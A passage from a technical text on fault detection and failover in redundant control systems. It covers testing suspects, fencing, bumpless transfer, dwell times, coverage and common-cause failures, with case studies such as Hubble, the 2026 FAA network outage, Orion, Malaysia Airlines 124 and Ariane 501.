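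However, a test input also moves the machine. Detecting a smaller fault requires a larger input. If an actuator has lost a fraction d of its effect, the command has to exceed 0.2/d, so a loss of 5 per cent would require a command above 4, which may be unsafe or beyond the actuator's range. With two motors on one steering rack, the controller can reduce the disturbance by adding 1 unit of torque to motor A and subtracting 1 from motor B. If both motors are healthy, the changes cancel. If A has lost 30 per cent of its effect, the total torque changes by only 0.3 units.

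An injected input can distinguish between two hypotheses only if they predict different readings. If the actuator is healthy but the sensor that measures its output reads 30 per cent low, the reading is again close to 0.7u. Telling a weak actuator from a bad sensor requires another measurement, such as the motor's current.

### What a passed test proves

How much a pass proves depends on how likely the fault was beforehand and on how often the test catches it. If p is the probability of a fault before the test, c the chance that the test catches the fault, and s the chance that a healthy unit passes, then

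P(fault after a pass) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s].

Suppose two units disagree and there is no other evidence, so each has probability p = 0.5 of being the faulty one. The test passes 95 per cent of healthy units. It detects 90 per cent of permanent faults but only 20 per cent of intermittent ones, because an intermittent fault is usually absent while the test runs.

| Type of fault | Probability of fault before | After a pass | After a fail |
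|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 50% | 10% | 95% |
| Intermittent | 50% | 46% | 80% |

A pass is thus good evidence against a permanent fault but almost none against an intermittent one. The probability of a fault after a pass also depends on earlier evidence. For example, if a comparison with two other channels had already put the probability of a permanent fault at 90 per cent, a pass would reduce it only to 49 per cent.

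Repeating the test helps, but it can take many repetitions. If the results are independent, it takes 13 passes in a row to bring the probability of an intermittent fault down to about 10 per cent, and a healthy unit has a 49 per cent chance of failing at least one of those tests. The results may not be independent, though. A joint that opens only when warm will pass any number of tests on a cold board, so technicians also have to vary the temperature, vibration and load.

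### The alpha-count

A system can also judge a component by its record in service. A simple error counter does this badly, because transient faults add up over the years and even a healthy component eventually reaches the limit. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues (2000), in *Threshold-Based Mechanisms to Discriminate Transient from Intermittent Faults*, describe a count that fades while the component works correctly. They call it the alpha-count:

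α(k) = α(k−1) + 1 if the component makes an error in cycle k,

α(k) = K × α(k−1) otherwise, with K between 0 and 1.

The system acts when the count α exceeds a limit. With K = 0.9, a limit of 3 and a component that makes an error every fourth cycle, the three clean cycles between errors multiply the count by 0.9³, or 0.73. After successive errors the count is 1, 1.73, 2.26, 2.65, 2.93 and 3.14, so it crosses the limit at the sixth error, 20 cycles after the first. If the component makes an error only every tenth cycle, the nine clean cycles between errors multiply the count by 0.39, and it never rises above 1.63.

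With these settings, an error every fifth cycle takes the count to 2.91 at most, so a component that is wrong a fifth of the time would stay in service. Raising K to 0.95 would catch it, but harmless disturbances would then also affect the count for longer. The count is more sensitive to bursts of errors than to the long-run error rate. With K = 0.9, any four errors within seven cycles push it over the limit, even if a single passing disturbance caused them all. For the same reason, errors that occur at random in one cycle out of ten will eventually cluster and push the count over the limit, although evenly spaced errors at the same rate never would. Designers therefore need a realistic model of when transient faults occur before they can choose K and the limit.

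### How much time a test can take

A test before failover must fit within the fault-tolerant time interval along with detection, switching and recovery, in which the backup brings the machine back under control. For example, a car that is drifting sideways when the backup takes over keeps drifting for a moment.

In the steering example, detection with a persistence counter takes 86 of the 200 milliseconds. If switching takes 20 and recovery 50, that leaves 44 milliseconds to locate and test the suspect, or two samples at 50 samples a second. The injected input from the actuator example could fit, since one reading can be enough to show whether the suspect caused the fault. The alpha-count could not, because the 20 cycles between the first and sixth errors last 400 milliseconds. A thorough memory test or a swap would also take too long.

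When its last two channels disagree, ARCS looks up earlier self-test results, which takes less time than running a new test. But the doubts described above still apply to a recent pass, especially for intermittent faults.

### Testing first or disconnecting first

The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the suspect is faulty. Let D be the harm to expect if a faulty component stays in command during the test, and L the loss from disconnecting a healthy one. If the test itself is reliable, disconnecting first is better when

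pD > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + D).

If D is 100 times L, the system should disconnect the suspect once the probability of a fault passes about 1 per cent. If D is only a ninth of L, it should wait for 90 per cent.

D is higher when the fault-tolerant time interval is short or the component can damage others. A hot standby of equal quality lowers L. Flight controls and steering often meet these conditions. Fail-silent modules go further, with the disconnection built into the component.

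Testing before failover makes sense when the machine is already in a safe state, when the suspect component is the last working channel, or when the backup has not run for years. It also makes sense when the fault may lie in something both channels share, because failover would then use up the spare without fixing the problem. Cutting the power can also destroy evidence, since it erases working memory and may make an intermittent fault disappear, so engineers like to save a copy of the memory first.

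The system can often act on a suspected fault while still testing for it. It can temporarily ignore a doubtful sensor, as ARCS does, or limit a suspect actuator to small movements during a test. Such reversible steps lower L, so the system can act on weaker evidence.

### Hubble, June and July 2021

The Hubble Space Telescope's payload computer, a 1980s design that coordinates the science instruments, stopped on 13 June 2021. The main computer stopped receiving the payload computer's regular "keep-alive" signal and put the instruments into safe mode. Observations ceased, but the telescope was in no immediate danger, so NASA could run tests before failover. NASA's updates, published as *Operations Underway to Restore Payload Computer on NASA's Hubble Space Telescope* (2021), describe the search for the fault.

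Controllers restarted the computer the next day, and it soon stopped again, which made a temporary disturbance an unlikely cause. Early evidence pointed to a degrading memory module. The computer uses one of four modules at a time, so the team tried to switch to another, but the command did not complete. Further attempts to bring modules online also failed.

The team then considered that a fault elsewhere might be causing the memory errors. It now suspected the central processor and the interface that connects it to other components. On 23 and 24 June, engineers turned on the backup payload computer for the first time since astronauts had installed it in 2009. They tried many combinations of primary and backup parts, but commands to write to memory or read from it failed in every one.

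NASA kept getting the same result but considered it highly unlikely that all these parts were faulty, so it turned its attention to hardware they shared. The candidates included the unit that formats commands and science data, and the power control unit, whose regulator supplies a constant five volts to the payload computer and its memory. A protection circuit signals the computer to stop if the voltage leaves the permitted range.

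By 14 July the team had concluded that the power control unit was the likely cause. Either the regulator's voltage was wrong, or the protection circuit had degraded and was stuck in the state that stops the computer. Commands from the ground failed to reset the unit, and engineers could not tell which fault it had. They did not need to, because a diagnosis only has to identify which replaceable unit contains the fault. Both parts were in the power control unit, and the remedy for either fault was to switch to the backup.

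NASA switched to the backup hardware on 15 July, and observations resumed two days later. The recovery supports the diagnosis but does not prove it, because NASA switched to a backup data-formatting unit and computer as well as the backup power unit. If the team had replaced only the memory module it first suspected, the telescope would have stayed idle.

### The US air traffic network, 13 November 2026

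The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much less time when its communications network became unstable. That Friday, L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the network, was at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, replacing a router, a device that directs data through a network. MeriTalk reports that the trouble began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. But controllers at times had intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), so they could not rely on switching lines.

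The FAA stopped departures nationwide while aircraft already in the air continued to land. This reduced the harm that a further loss of radio or radar could do, which gave technicians more time.

Locating the source of the nationwide ground stop took hours. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, cites people familiar with the matter who said an FAA employee helped trace the disruption to El Dorado. It also cites a review by Cisco, the maker of the network's older routers, which blamed L3Harris for detecting the instability late. Cisco has an interest in who is blamed, but the network had a similar problem in 2009, when a technician set up a router wrongly and the tool for locating the failure did not work properly. That delayed the repair by five hours, according to Ammon News' *FAA probe zeroes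 in on culprit of nationwide ground stop*, a reprint of a CNN report.

In 2026 the search led to two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had installed a new router three weeks earlier. Data was flooding the network, with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. According to the FAA's statement, quoted in AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation*, L3Harris "blocked those two locations and the network stabilized." Technicians also turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

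When L3Harris blocked both sites, it also tested whether they were involved in the fault. The recovery is strong evidence that traffic from at least one of them kept the flood going, but it does not show whether blocking one would have been enough or what was wrong there. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was still asking the next day whether the cause was a faulty installation, a faulty configuration or a bad router. Reconnecting the sites one at a time could have narrowed this down, but it would have risked another flood in a network that was guiding aircraft.

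Investigators examined the equipment in an L3Harris laboratory in Florida. On 25 November, CNN cited a single unnamed source familiar with the investigation, who said that investigators had recreated the failure in a laboratory and traced it to an overlooked setting that affected how the new router worked with decades-old routers. The investigators were still preparing their report.

Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, Juniper Networks, said the device performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail". If that is right, the new router could have passed a test on its own. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes that 68 devices of the same model were already in operation. Their successful record suggests that the model does not cause a flood by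 itself, but not that it is safe in every position and with every line.

In testimony to Congress on 1 December, Bedford added another suspect, the fibre-optic line. A technician had tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. When he returned on 13 November he again had difficulty, not realising that a fault in the primary fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, which caused a cascade of messages on a backup copper line. On this account, the bad line caused the October failure, although the problem appeared in the router. Testing the line separately before the second attempt might have revealed the fault.

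L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the router itself was sound and that L3Harris had configured and placed it wrongly, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco's review likewise found that routers with the broadcasting feature belonged at the centre of a network, not its edge.

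These explanations can all be partly true, since the flood may have required the setting, the faulty line and the old routers together. The laboratory could check this by trying to reproduce the failure with a sound line, then with the setting changed, then with different routers. Bedford called his account preliminary, and WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that the analysis was still under review.

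A faithful reproduction also requires the network's records from that afternoon, and the two sides disagree about access to them. Duffy told the Senate on 2 December that L3Harris had not handed over the logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November.

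## Disconnecting the faulty component and connecting the backup

When a system replaces a channel, it has to take command away from the old channel before giving it to the new one, because two channels that command the same machine can work against each other even when both are healthy.

Suppose each motor in the steer-by-wire car has its own controller, and the driver asks for a wheel angle of 10 degrees. Controller A's sensor reads 0.2 degrees too high, too little to trip an alarm. If the controllers are otherwise identical, the wheels settle at 9.9 degrees, where A reads 10.1 and B reads 9.9. A applies torque to reduce the angle, while B applies torque to increase it. Each controller has an integrator, which adds up the error over time, so even a small lasting error produces a strong correction. The two torques grow in opposite directions until the motors reach their limits, although the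 wheels barely move. The motors heat up, and the steering responds badly to the next bend because both integrators must first unwind.

Disconnecting the faulty channel first leaves a short gap in which no channel is in command. Mitsubishi Electric, which makes programmable controllers for factories, advertises a switching time of about 10 milliseconds for one redundant system and says the outputs hold their last value for less than 100 milliseconds. If a car's steering system held its output while the driver was turning the wheels at 20 degrees a second, the wheels would be 0.2 degrees behind the driver's command after 10 milliseconds and 2 degrees behind after 100.

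### Ways to take command from a channel

The most direct method is to cut the power between the channel and its actuator. This works whatever the faulty software is doing, but only if the actuator is harmless without power. For example, an unpowered steering motor has to go slack rather than lock, so that the other motor can still steer.

A system can also leave the channel running but block its outputs, which allows further tests. Hitt and Mulcare describe systems with three or more channels in which a majority of the channels can disable a failed channel's output. Requiring a majority prevents a single faulty channel from shutting down the healthy ones.

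Channels that share a network can use a lock that only one of them may hold. The holder has to keep renewing the lock, so a crashed channel cannot hold it forever. If the lock lasts 50 milliseconds after each renewal and the channels' clocks may differ in speed by 1 per cent, the standby has to wait 50.5 milliseconds before it takes the lock. When the old channel has crashed, its renewals stop immediately, so most of the wait overlaps with detection. A channel that sends wrong commands may keep renewing the lock, in which case the wait starts only when the system refuses a renewal. In the steering example, detection and recovery take 136 of the 200 milliseconds, so the full wait would use most of the remaining 64.

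A lock alone does not stop late commands. The old channel may confirm that it holds the lock, freeze for 100 milliseconds, and then send its command after the standby has taken over. Engineers prevent this with a method called fencing. The system gives each new lock holder a higher number, which the holder attaches to every command. The actuator's electronics reject any command with a lower number than the highest they have received. If the old channel has number 7 and the standby has number 8, the late command has no effect. The check has to be at the actuator, because a check inside the old channel can be out of date by the time the command arrives.

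### When the disconnection fails

Mitsubishi Electric warns that an output may stay on or off when a relay or transistor in the output circuit fails. All outputs may also turn on if an error occurs in a part that the processor cannot monitor. The company therefore tells customers to build a safety circuit outside the controller.

A relay's contacts can weld together, a common failure that prevents the relay from cutting the power. Using two relays in series helps because opening either one cuts the power. If each fails to open once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. However, a single current surge can weld both, and the extra relay can also open by mistake and disconnect a healthy actuator.

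The system should confirm the disconnection before the standby takes command, for example by measuring the current to the faulty actuator. If current still flows, the system can open a breaker further upstream, though this may also cut off healthy equipment. Alternatively, the backup actuator may have to overpower the faulty one. If one of a car's two steering motors is stuck applying 4 units of torque in the wrong direction and the other can supply 6, only 2 units remain for steering. That might be enough to keep the car straight while it brakes, but not to continue the journey.

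### Checking the standby

Before a standby takes over, the system needs to check that the standby's hardware works, its inputs are current, and it has the right state, including targets and operating modes. A sensor value that froze ten minutes ago can look normal, so each input should have a time or sequence number. If an operator raised a furnace's target from 600 to 800 degrees and the standby did not receive the change, it would pass every hardware test but cool the furnace back to 600 degrees after taking over.

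During normal operation, the system keeps the results of these checks up to date so it can look them up when it needs the standby.

Some of Mitsubishi Electric's redundant controllers reject a requested switch if the standby has an error, and report "CAN'T SWITCH". They also reject it if the tracking cable between the two controllers has failed. Without the cable, the standby stops receiving the active controller's data, so its state is soon out of date. It also cannot distinguish a failed controller from a broken cable. If it took over whenever the cable stopped carrying data, both controllers could end up in control at the same time. But this safeguard also lets one broken cable block a switch between two working controllers, so technicians need to repair it quickly.

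Siemens' *S7-1500R/H redundant system* (2024) describes a similar restriction. The customer's program can stop the primary controller only while the system is running redundantly, so it cannot accidentally stop the only running controller.

Refusing to switch to a faulty backup is sensible while the active controller still works, but if that controller has stopped, refusing leaves the system without control. A factory can often shut down safely, whereas an aircraft may have to use a backup with a known fault. Designers therefore need to decide which faults should block a takeover. For example, a broken output circuit should block it because the backup could not fly the aircraft, but the loss of a maintenance display should not.

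A healthy standby may be useless if the fault lies in shared hardware, as it probably did on Hubble. Mitsubishi Electric gives another example in its manual for a pair of modules that connect factory equipment to a network. Both share a base unit with the equipment's other modules. If an error in one of those other modules causes a switch to the standby, the standby detects the same error and both network modules stop.

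### Transfer without a jump

A healthy standby can still disturb the machine if its first command differs from the last one. Many controllers compute their command u as

u = Ke + I,

where e is the error, K is the gain and I is the value of the integrator.

Suppose the gain is 2, the error is 0.5 and the present command is 3. A backup that starts with its integrator at zero sends 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, so the command drops suddenly from 3 to 1. To avoid this, the backup chooses the integrator value that reproduces the present command:

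I = u − Ke = 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.

The backup's first command is then 1 + 2 = 3, and the integrator works normally from there. If it adds the error multiplied by the elapsed time in seconds, a 20-millisecond sample adds 0.01, and the next command is 3.01 if the error has not changed. If the backup has a gain of 4 instead, the integrator starts at 1 and the first command is still 3.

A hot standby has to repeat this calculation in every cycle. If its integrator runs freely, it accumulates errors that the standby cannot correct. Suppose the active controller keeps its error at zero, but the standby's sensor reading differs by 0.1. After one minute, the standby's integrator has grown by 6, and a takeover would shift the command by about that much.

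### Copying state from a faulty channel

Matching the present command makes sense only if that command is right. Suppose a fault has driven the command from 3 to 9 while the control error is still 0.5. A backup that matches the command sets its integrator to 8 and also sends 9, so disconnecting the faulty channel does not remove the wrong command.

Feedback will eventually correct this, but perhaps too late. The integrator holds 6 units too many, and if the actuator overshoots and the error averages −1, removing the excess takes six seconds. The gain term offsets some of it in the meantime, but the steering example allows only 200 milliseconds for the whole failover.

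The backup should therefore match either a value that the suspect channel did not produce alone, such as the median of several channels' commands, or a command saved before the fault. A command saved just before the alarm may already be wrong, because the persistence counter took 86 milliseconds on average to detect the fault. At 50 samples a second, that delay affects about the last four saved commands, and a slow drift may have corrupted many more.

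A sensor on the actuator measures its true position, but the faulty command may have put it there. In that case the backup should move the actuator quickly to the right position, because a correct command is more important than a smooth transfer. Going from 9 to 3 in 50 milliseconds requires a rate of 120 units a second, and the designer has to check that the machine can withstand it.

Hitt and Mulcare distinguish two ways to restore a computer's state. Backward recovery returns to an earlier consistent state without anyone having to work out what the fault damaged. Forward recovery repairs the present state, which requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A control system often needs some of both. For example, a car's controller can restore its memory from 100 milliseconds ago, but the car has moved since then. The controller can take targets and operating modes from the saved copy but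 has to measure position and speed again.

### Repeated switching and the minimum dwell time

Even with smooth transfers, switching back and forth too fast can make a machine unstable, although each controller is stable by itself. Suppose a machine has a position error a and a speed error b. In one cycle, controller 1 changes them to 2b and 0, which stops the unwanted motion but leaves the machine in the wrong place. Controller 2 changes them to 0 and 2a, which corrects the position but leaves unwanted motion. Either controller alone removes any error within two cycles, but alternating between them every cycle can double the error each time.

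| Cycle | Controller 1 alone (a, b) | Controllers 1 and 2 in turn (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |

When the controllers take turns, each doubles the error the other has just left. The solution is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time a controller must stay in command before another switch, and two cycles are enough here.

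Most real controllers reduce errors gradually. Suppose that under either controller, the size of the error after t seconds is at most c × e^(−t/τ) times its starting size. The factor c allows for an initial increase, and τ sets how fast the error then fades. The error is sure to be smaller at each switch than at the one before if the dwell time T satisfies

T > τ ln c.

With c = 4 and τ = 0.5 seconds, T must be more than 0.69 seconds. This limit is conservative, and many pairs of controllers tolerate faster switching.

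The dwell time should not keep a failed channel in command. If the backup fails after 0.1 seconds, waiting another 0.6 seconds could be worse than a second switch. Designers can apply the dwell time only to optional switches, such as a return to the preferred channel. They can also use separate thresholds, so that a channel loses command when its residual exceeds 3 but becomes eligible again only when the residual falls below 2. With a single threshold of 3, a residual that hovers around 3 would cause repeated switching.

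### Orion's computers on Artemis II

NASA's Orion spacecraft carried four astronauts around the Moon in 2026. All its working flight computers send commands all the time, and the equipment that receives them selects which to use, so there is no active channel that must hand over command.

Orion has two vehicle management computers, each with two flight computer modules. Each module has two processors that run the same software in step. Their results must match exactly before the module sends a command, according to HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail*. If a hardware failure or radiation upset makes them differ, the module stops all its outputs. It does not identify which processor is wrong, because three other modules can do the work.

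Orion's network makes this exact comparison possible by giving all modules a common time and delivering critical messages on a fixed schedule. TechRadar's *'We can lose three [computers] and still ride through’* reports that the system also disconnects, resets and resynchronises a module that misses a deadline.

The commands go to eight power and data units, which control the valves, thrusters and heaters. Cole (2015), in *Orion spacecraft's avionics designed for reliability in deep space*, quotes NASA's avionics manager, Matthew Lemke, as saying that each unit has a priority table and uses the command from computer 1 if there is one, and otherwise the command from computer 2. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026) quotes an article by Logan Kugler that describes the same order continuing to the third and fourth modules. When a module stops sending commands, the next module's command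 is already available to the unit.

Lemke contrasts Orion's method with that of the space shuttle, whose four computers voted on each output. Orion's method is simpler, but it relies heavily on the comparison inside each module. If both processors in module 1 receive the same wrong input, they can produce the same wrong command, and a unit that follows its priority table will use that command even if the other three modules disagree. An error in the software could affect all four modules, so Orion also has a backup computer with separately written software.

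According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, a silent module resets itself, gets data from the other modules on where the spacecraft is and what is happening, and rejoins them within 22 seconds. This avoids reusing the module's own memory, which the upset may have corrupted. If only one other module is still working, the returning module cannot check the data against a second source.

Nate Uitenbroek, who leads software integration for Orion at NASA, told reporters that the spacecraft could lose three modules within those 22 seconds and continue on the last. NASA chose four modules partly because Orion may still need to fire its thrusters in the Van Allen belts, regions of trapped radiation around the Earth. Orion's first test flight, in 2014, passed through the belts with two flight computers. Cole recounts that the builder's avionics director reported no bit errors in the data network on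 that flight. This is good evidence that the network is reliable, but it doesn't show that the modules can recover from an upset.

A reset also interrupts everything the module was doing. Honeywell engineers explain in Tech Briefs that when a processor pair stops to recover, every program on it has to wait. They developed a method that keeps the pair running under certain conditions, so only the program using the affected resource has to recover.

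### Malaysia Airlines flight 124

Returning a component to service automatically after a reset suits radiation upsets, because the reset usually removes their effects. A reset does not repair a broken sensor. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur began using a sensor that had failed four years earlier.

The aircraft was climbing through about 38,000 feet when the crew saw a low airspeed warning. The display then showed the aircraft close to both its maximum speed and its stall speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the aircraft climbed another 2,000 feet. The crew then returned to Perth and landed safely.

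The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), traces the cause to a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers and six gyroscopes. Accelerometer 5 failed in June 2001, and the unit stopped using it. Unlike most failed accelerometers, which output zero, it kept producing high values. A maintenance computer recorded the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record at start-up, so after a restart the software no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as faulty.

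About a second before the upset, accelerometer 6 also failed. The software correctly detected, located and excluded the faulty accelerometer, but at the same moment it readmitted accelerometer 5 to the flight control calculations. Using accelerometer 5 caused the harm, because the autopilot and the primary flight computer then received false accelerations.

The software error had been present in every version. Other functions suppressed its effect in one version, but an update in December 1998 exposed it again. Later versions also let the unit readmit hardware after a transient fault if no further fault appeared. This rule is reasonable for transient faults, but it has to exclude components with permanent faults.

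The certification tests missed the error because none of them reproduced the sequence that triggered it. An accelerometer had to fail with a high output, the unit had to restart, and a second accelerometer had to fail badly while the first still gave high values. The manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, but no false outputs had been reported from them, so the problem had not been noticed in service either.

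The airline was not required to replace the unit after the first failure. The unit was designed to keep working with failed parts so that airlines could postpone repairs, and Boeing told investigators that operators decided whether to remove it at that stage for economic reasons rather than safety. Leaving the unit in place meant that its software could start using the faulty accelerometer again.

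Another protection made the upset less severe. The primary flight computer compared the unit's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and selected a middle value for some of them. Boeing had kept this function even though analysis and tests during development had suggested that the false outputs it was meant to limit could not occur.

The US regulator ordered operators to return to the older version that suppressed the error. The manufacturer then wrote a new version and tested it by making several internal parts fail and switching the power off and on.

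### Rules for returning a channel to service

Flight 124 shows that a system must keep its record of a permanent fault after losing power. It should store the record in non-volatile memory and read it before using the component. If it cannot read the record, it should keep the component disconnected until a test or a technician has cleared it.

People can also clear a fault too early. Mitsubishi Electric warns that the error-clearing function on its network modules clears all current errors at once, including some that should not yet be cleared. If the cause of an error is still present, the error can keep returning. The module keeps cleared errors in its event history, so a technician can check whether an error has occurred before.

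In the same redundant design, if module 1 fails, the plant can continue on module 2, but the redundant system will not start again after a reset or power cut while module 1 is faulty. A technician who restarts the system to clear an alarm could therefore stop a running plant. The manufacturer tells customers to replace module 1 immediately.

The procedure for a failed backup controller in *S7-1500R/H redundant system* is to remove the error, start the controller and synchronise it with the primary before redundant operation resumes. The primary controls the plant throughout, so any fault remaining in the backup can appear while the backup is not in control.

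The same approach works for a sensor. The system can compare its readings with those of healthy sensors for a while before relying on it. This would very probably have exposed the fault in accelerometer 5, because its output was far too high and four other accelerometers still worked. Detecting an intermittent fault may take a longer trial, and a learned controller needs a different kind of evidence.

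Limiting how many times a component can return to service catches some faults that a trial misses. Suppose Orion's module 1 had an intermittent fault that reappeared a minute after each reset. If the power and data units followed their priority table literally, they would switch back to module 1 every time it rejoined. With a limit of, say, three resets in an hour, the module would stay silent after the third reset until engineers had examined its records.

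## How much a backup adds, and when it fails with the original

Suppose a channel fails at random, on average λ times an hour. Its chance of surviving a mission of t hours is e^(−λt). With one failure per 10,000 hours and a ten-hour flight, λt is 0.001, so a single channel fails on about 1,000 flights in a million. A second channel can reduce this to about 1 flight in a million, but only if every failover works and nothing disables both channels together.

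### Two channels with imperfect coverage

Two running channels can complete the mission in two ways. Both may survive, with probability e^(−2x). Or exactly one may fail, with probability 2e^(−x)(1 − e^(−x)), and the system may handle the fault successfully, with probability c, its coverage. The reliability R, the probability that the system completes the mission, is therefore

R = e^(−2x) + 2c e^(−x)(1 − e^(−x)) = 2c e^(−x) + (1 − 2c) e^(−2x).

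For x = 0.001, this gives:

| Coverage c | Failures per million missions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 201 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1,998 |

At a coverage of 0.99, 20 of the 21 failures each come from a single fault that the system mishandled. Halving the channels' failure rate would cut the total to about 10, while raising the coverage to 0.999 would cut it to 3.

At a coverage of 0.5, the second term of the formula disappears and R equals e^(−x), the reliability of one channel. The backup adds nothing because the system has twice as many channels that can fail and survives half of the faults. A system that compares two channels and guesses which one is wrong has a coverage of 0.5, even if it detects every fault.

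The formula assumes that a mishandled fault in either channel stops the system. In some designs a fault in the standby cannot affect the output, so only the active channel's faults need coverage. A coverage of 0.99 then gives about 11 failures per million, and even a coverage of zero is no worse than having one channel.

### What testing adds and what its delay costs

When the two units disagree, the system can test them instead of guessing which one is faulty. The self-test in the earlier example passes 95 per cent of healthy units and detects 90 per cent of permanent faults. Suppose both units run it, and the system guesses only if both pass or both fail.

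| Faulty unit | Healthy unit | Probability | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 85.5% | 100% |
| Passes | Passes | 9.5% | 50% |
| Fails | Fails | 4.5% | 50% |
| Passes | Fails | 0.5% | 0% |

The system chooses correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. If everything else works, its coverage is also 92.5 per cent, and failures fall from 1,000 to 151 per million. The test catches only 20 per cent of intermittent faults, so coverage for these is 57.5 per cent and failures fall only to 850 per million.

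The test also takes time, and a correct choice is useless if it comes too late. Coverage is then

c = a × s,

where a is the chance of choosing correctly and s is the chance that the failover finishes before the fault does harm. If 2 per cent of faults do harm before the test ends, coverage drops from 0.925 to 0.907, which means 188 failures per million. A longer test might raise a to 0.97 but let 10 per cent of faults do harm first. Coverage would then be 0.873, with 255 failures per million, so the more accurate test would make the system less reliable.

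### Faults hidden in the standby

The calculation so far assumes that the standby works when the mission starts. An idle standby can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. If it fails at a rate λ and technicians test it every T hours, the chance that it has failed grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next. On average, the fraction of time it is unavailable is

U ≈ λT/2.

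A standby that fails 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years, has an average unavailability of U = 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or 4.4 per cent, if it is tested yearly. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.37 per cent. If the active channel fails at the same rate, it will fail while the standby is already down about once every 260 years with yearly tests and once every 3,100 years with monthly ones.

Testing more often eventually does harm if the standby cannot take over during a test. Suppose each test takes it out of service for two hours. This adds 2/T to U, and the total is lowest when

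T = √(2 × 2 / 0.00001) ≈ 632 hours,

or about 26 days. Weekly tests would leave the standby unavailable 1.3 per cent of the time, twice as much as monthly ones.

A test also misses some faults, and these accumulate until someone replaces the unit. If the test misses a tenth of all faults, the missed ones make the standby unavailable for an average of about 4.4 per cent of the time over ten years, more than ten times as much as the faults that monthly tests find. Occasionally running the machine on the standby can reveal some of the faults that the test misses.

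### Shared causes and the beta factor

The calculation also has to include common-cause failures, such as those from a flood, a power surge or a maintenance mistake. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. If β is 5 per cent and a channel's probability of failure per mission, x, is 0.001, shared causes add 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 failures per million missions.

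| Coverage c | Failures per million, no shared causes | Failures per million, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 21 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 201 | 241 |

With perfect coverage, shared causes account for 50 of the 51 failures. Adding a third identical channel would remove most of the remaining one but none of the 50. A backup that shares a fraction β of the original's failures can reduce failures by a factor of at most 1/β, or 20 in this case.

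Engineers estimate β from operating records or from checklists about separation, design and maintenance. The result is an average over many kinds of failure, so it can be misleading for any one of them. If two identical channels run the same program on the same input, the fraction of software failures they share is close to 1.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up soon after its launch on 4 June 1996. Its two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's motion and orientation, had identical hardware and software, and one was a hot standby for the other. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a program carried over from the Ariane 4.

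The program aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement carried over from Ariane 4. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large and the conversion failed. The developers had found seven variables that could cause such an error, but they protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. This variable was one of those left unprotected.

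The standby unit stopped 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the active unit stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer could not switch to the standby, which had already stopped in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit sent diagnostic data instead of going silent. The main computer read this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket broke up at 39 seconds.

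Both units were healthy, but they shut down because their specification required the processor to stop after any software exception, an error that interrupts a program. The Board attributes this rule to a habit of considering only random hardware failures, for which a backup is a sensible remedy.

A hardware test during the Ariane 5 flight would have passed and changed nothing. The units could not restart, because a unit that has lost its orientation cannot easily recalculate it in flight. Identifying which program had caused the exception would have helped, because stopping only that program, which handled alignment, would have kept the measurements coming. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended confining exceptions to the program that caused them where feasible. The input could not be quarantined because it was the rocket's own motion, which the units had to keep measuring.

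Engineers would have found the defect if they had tested a unit on the ground, using a turntable and simulated accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

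### The UK flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

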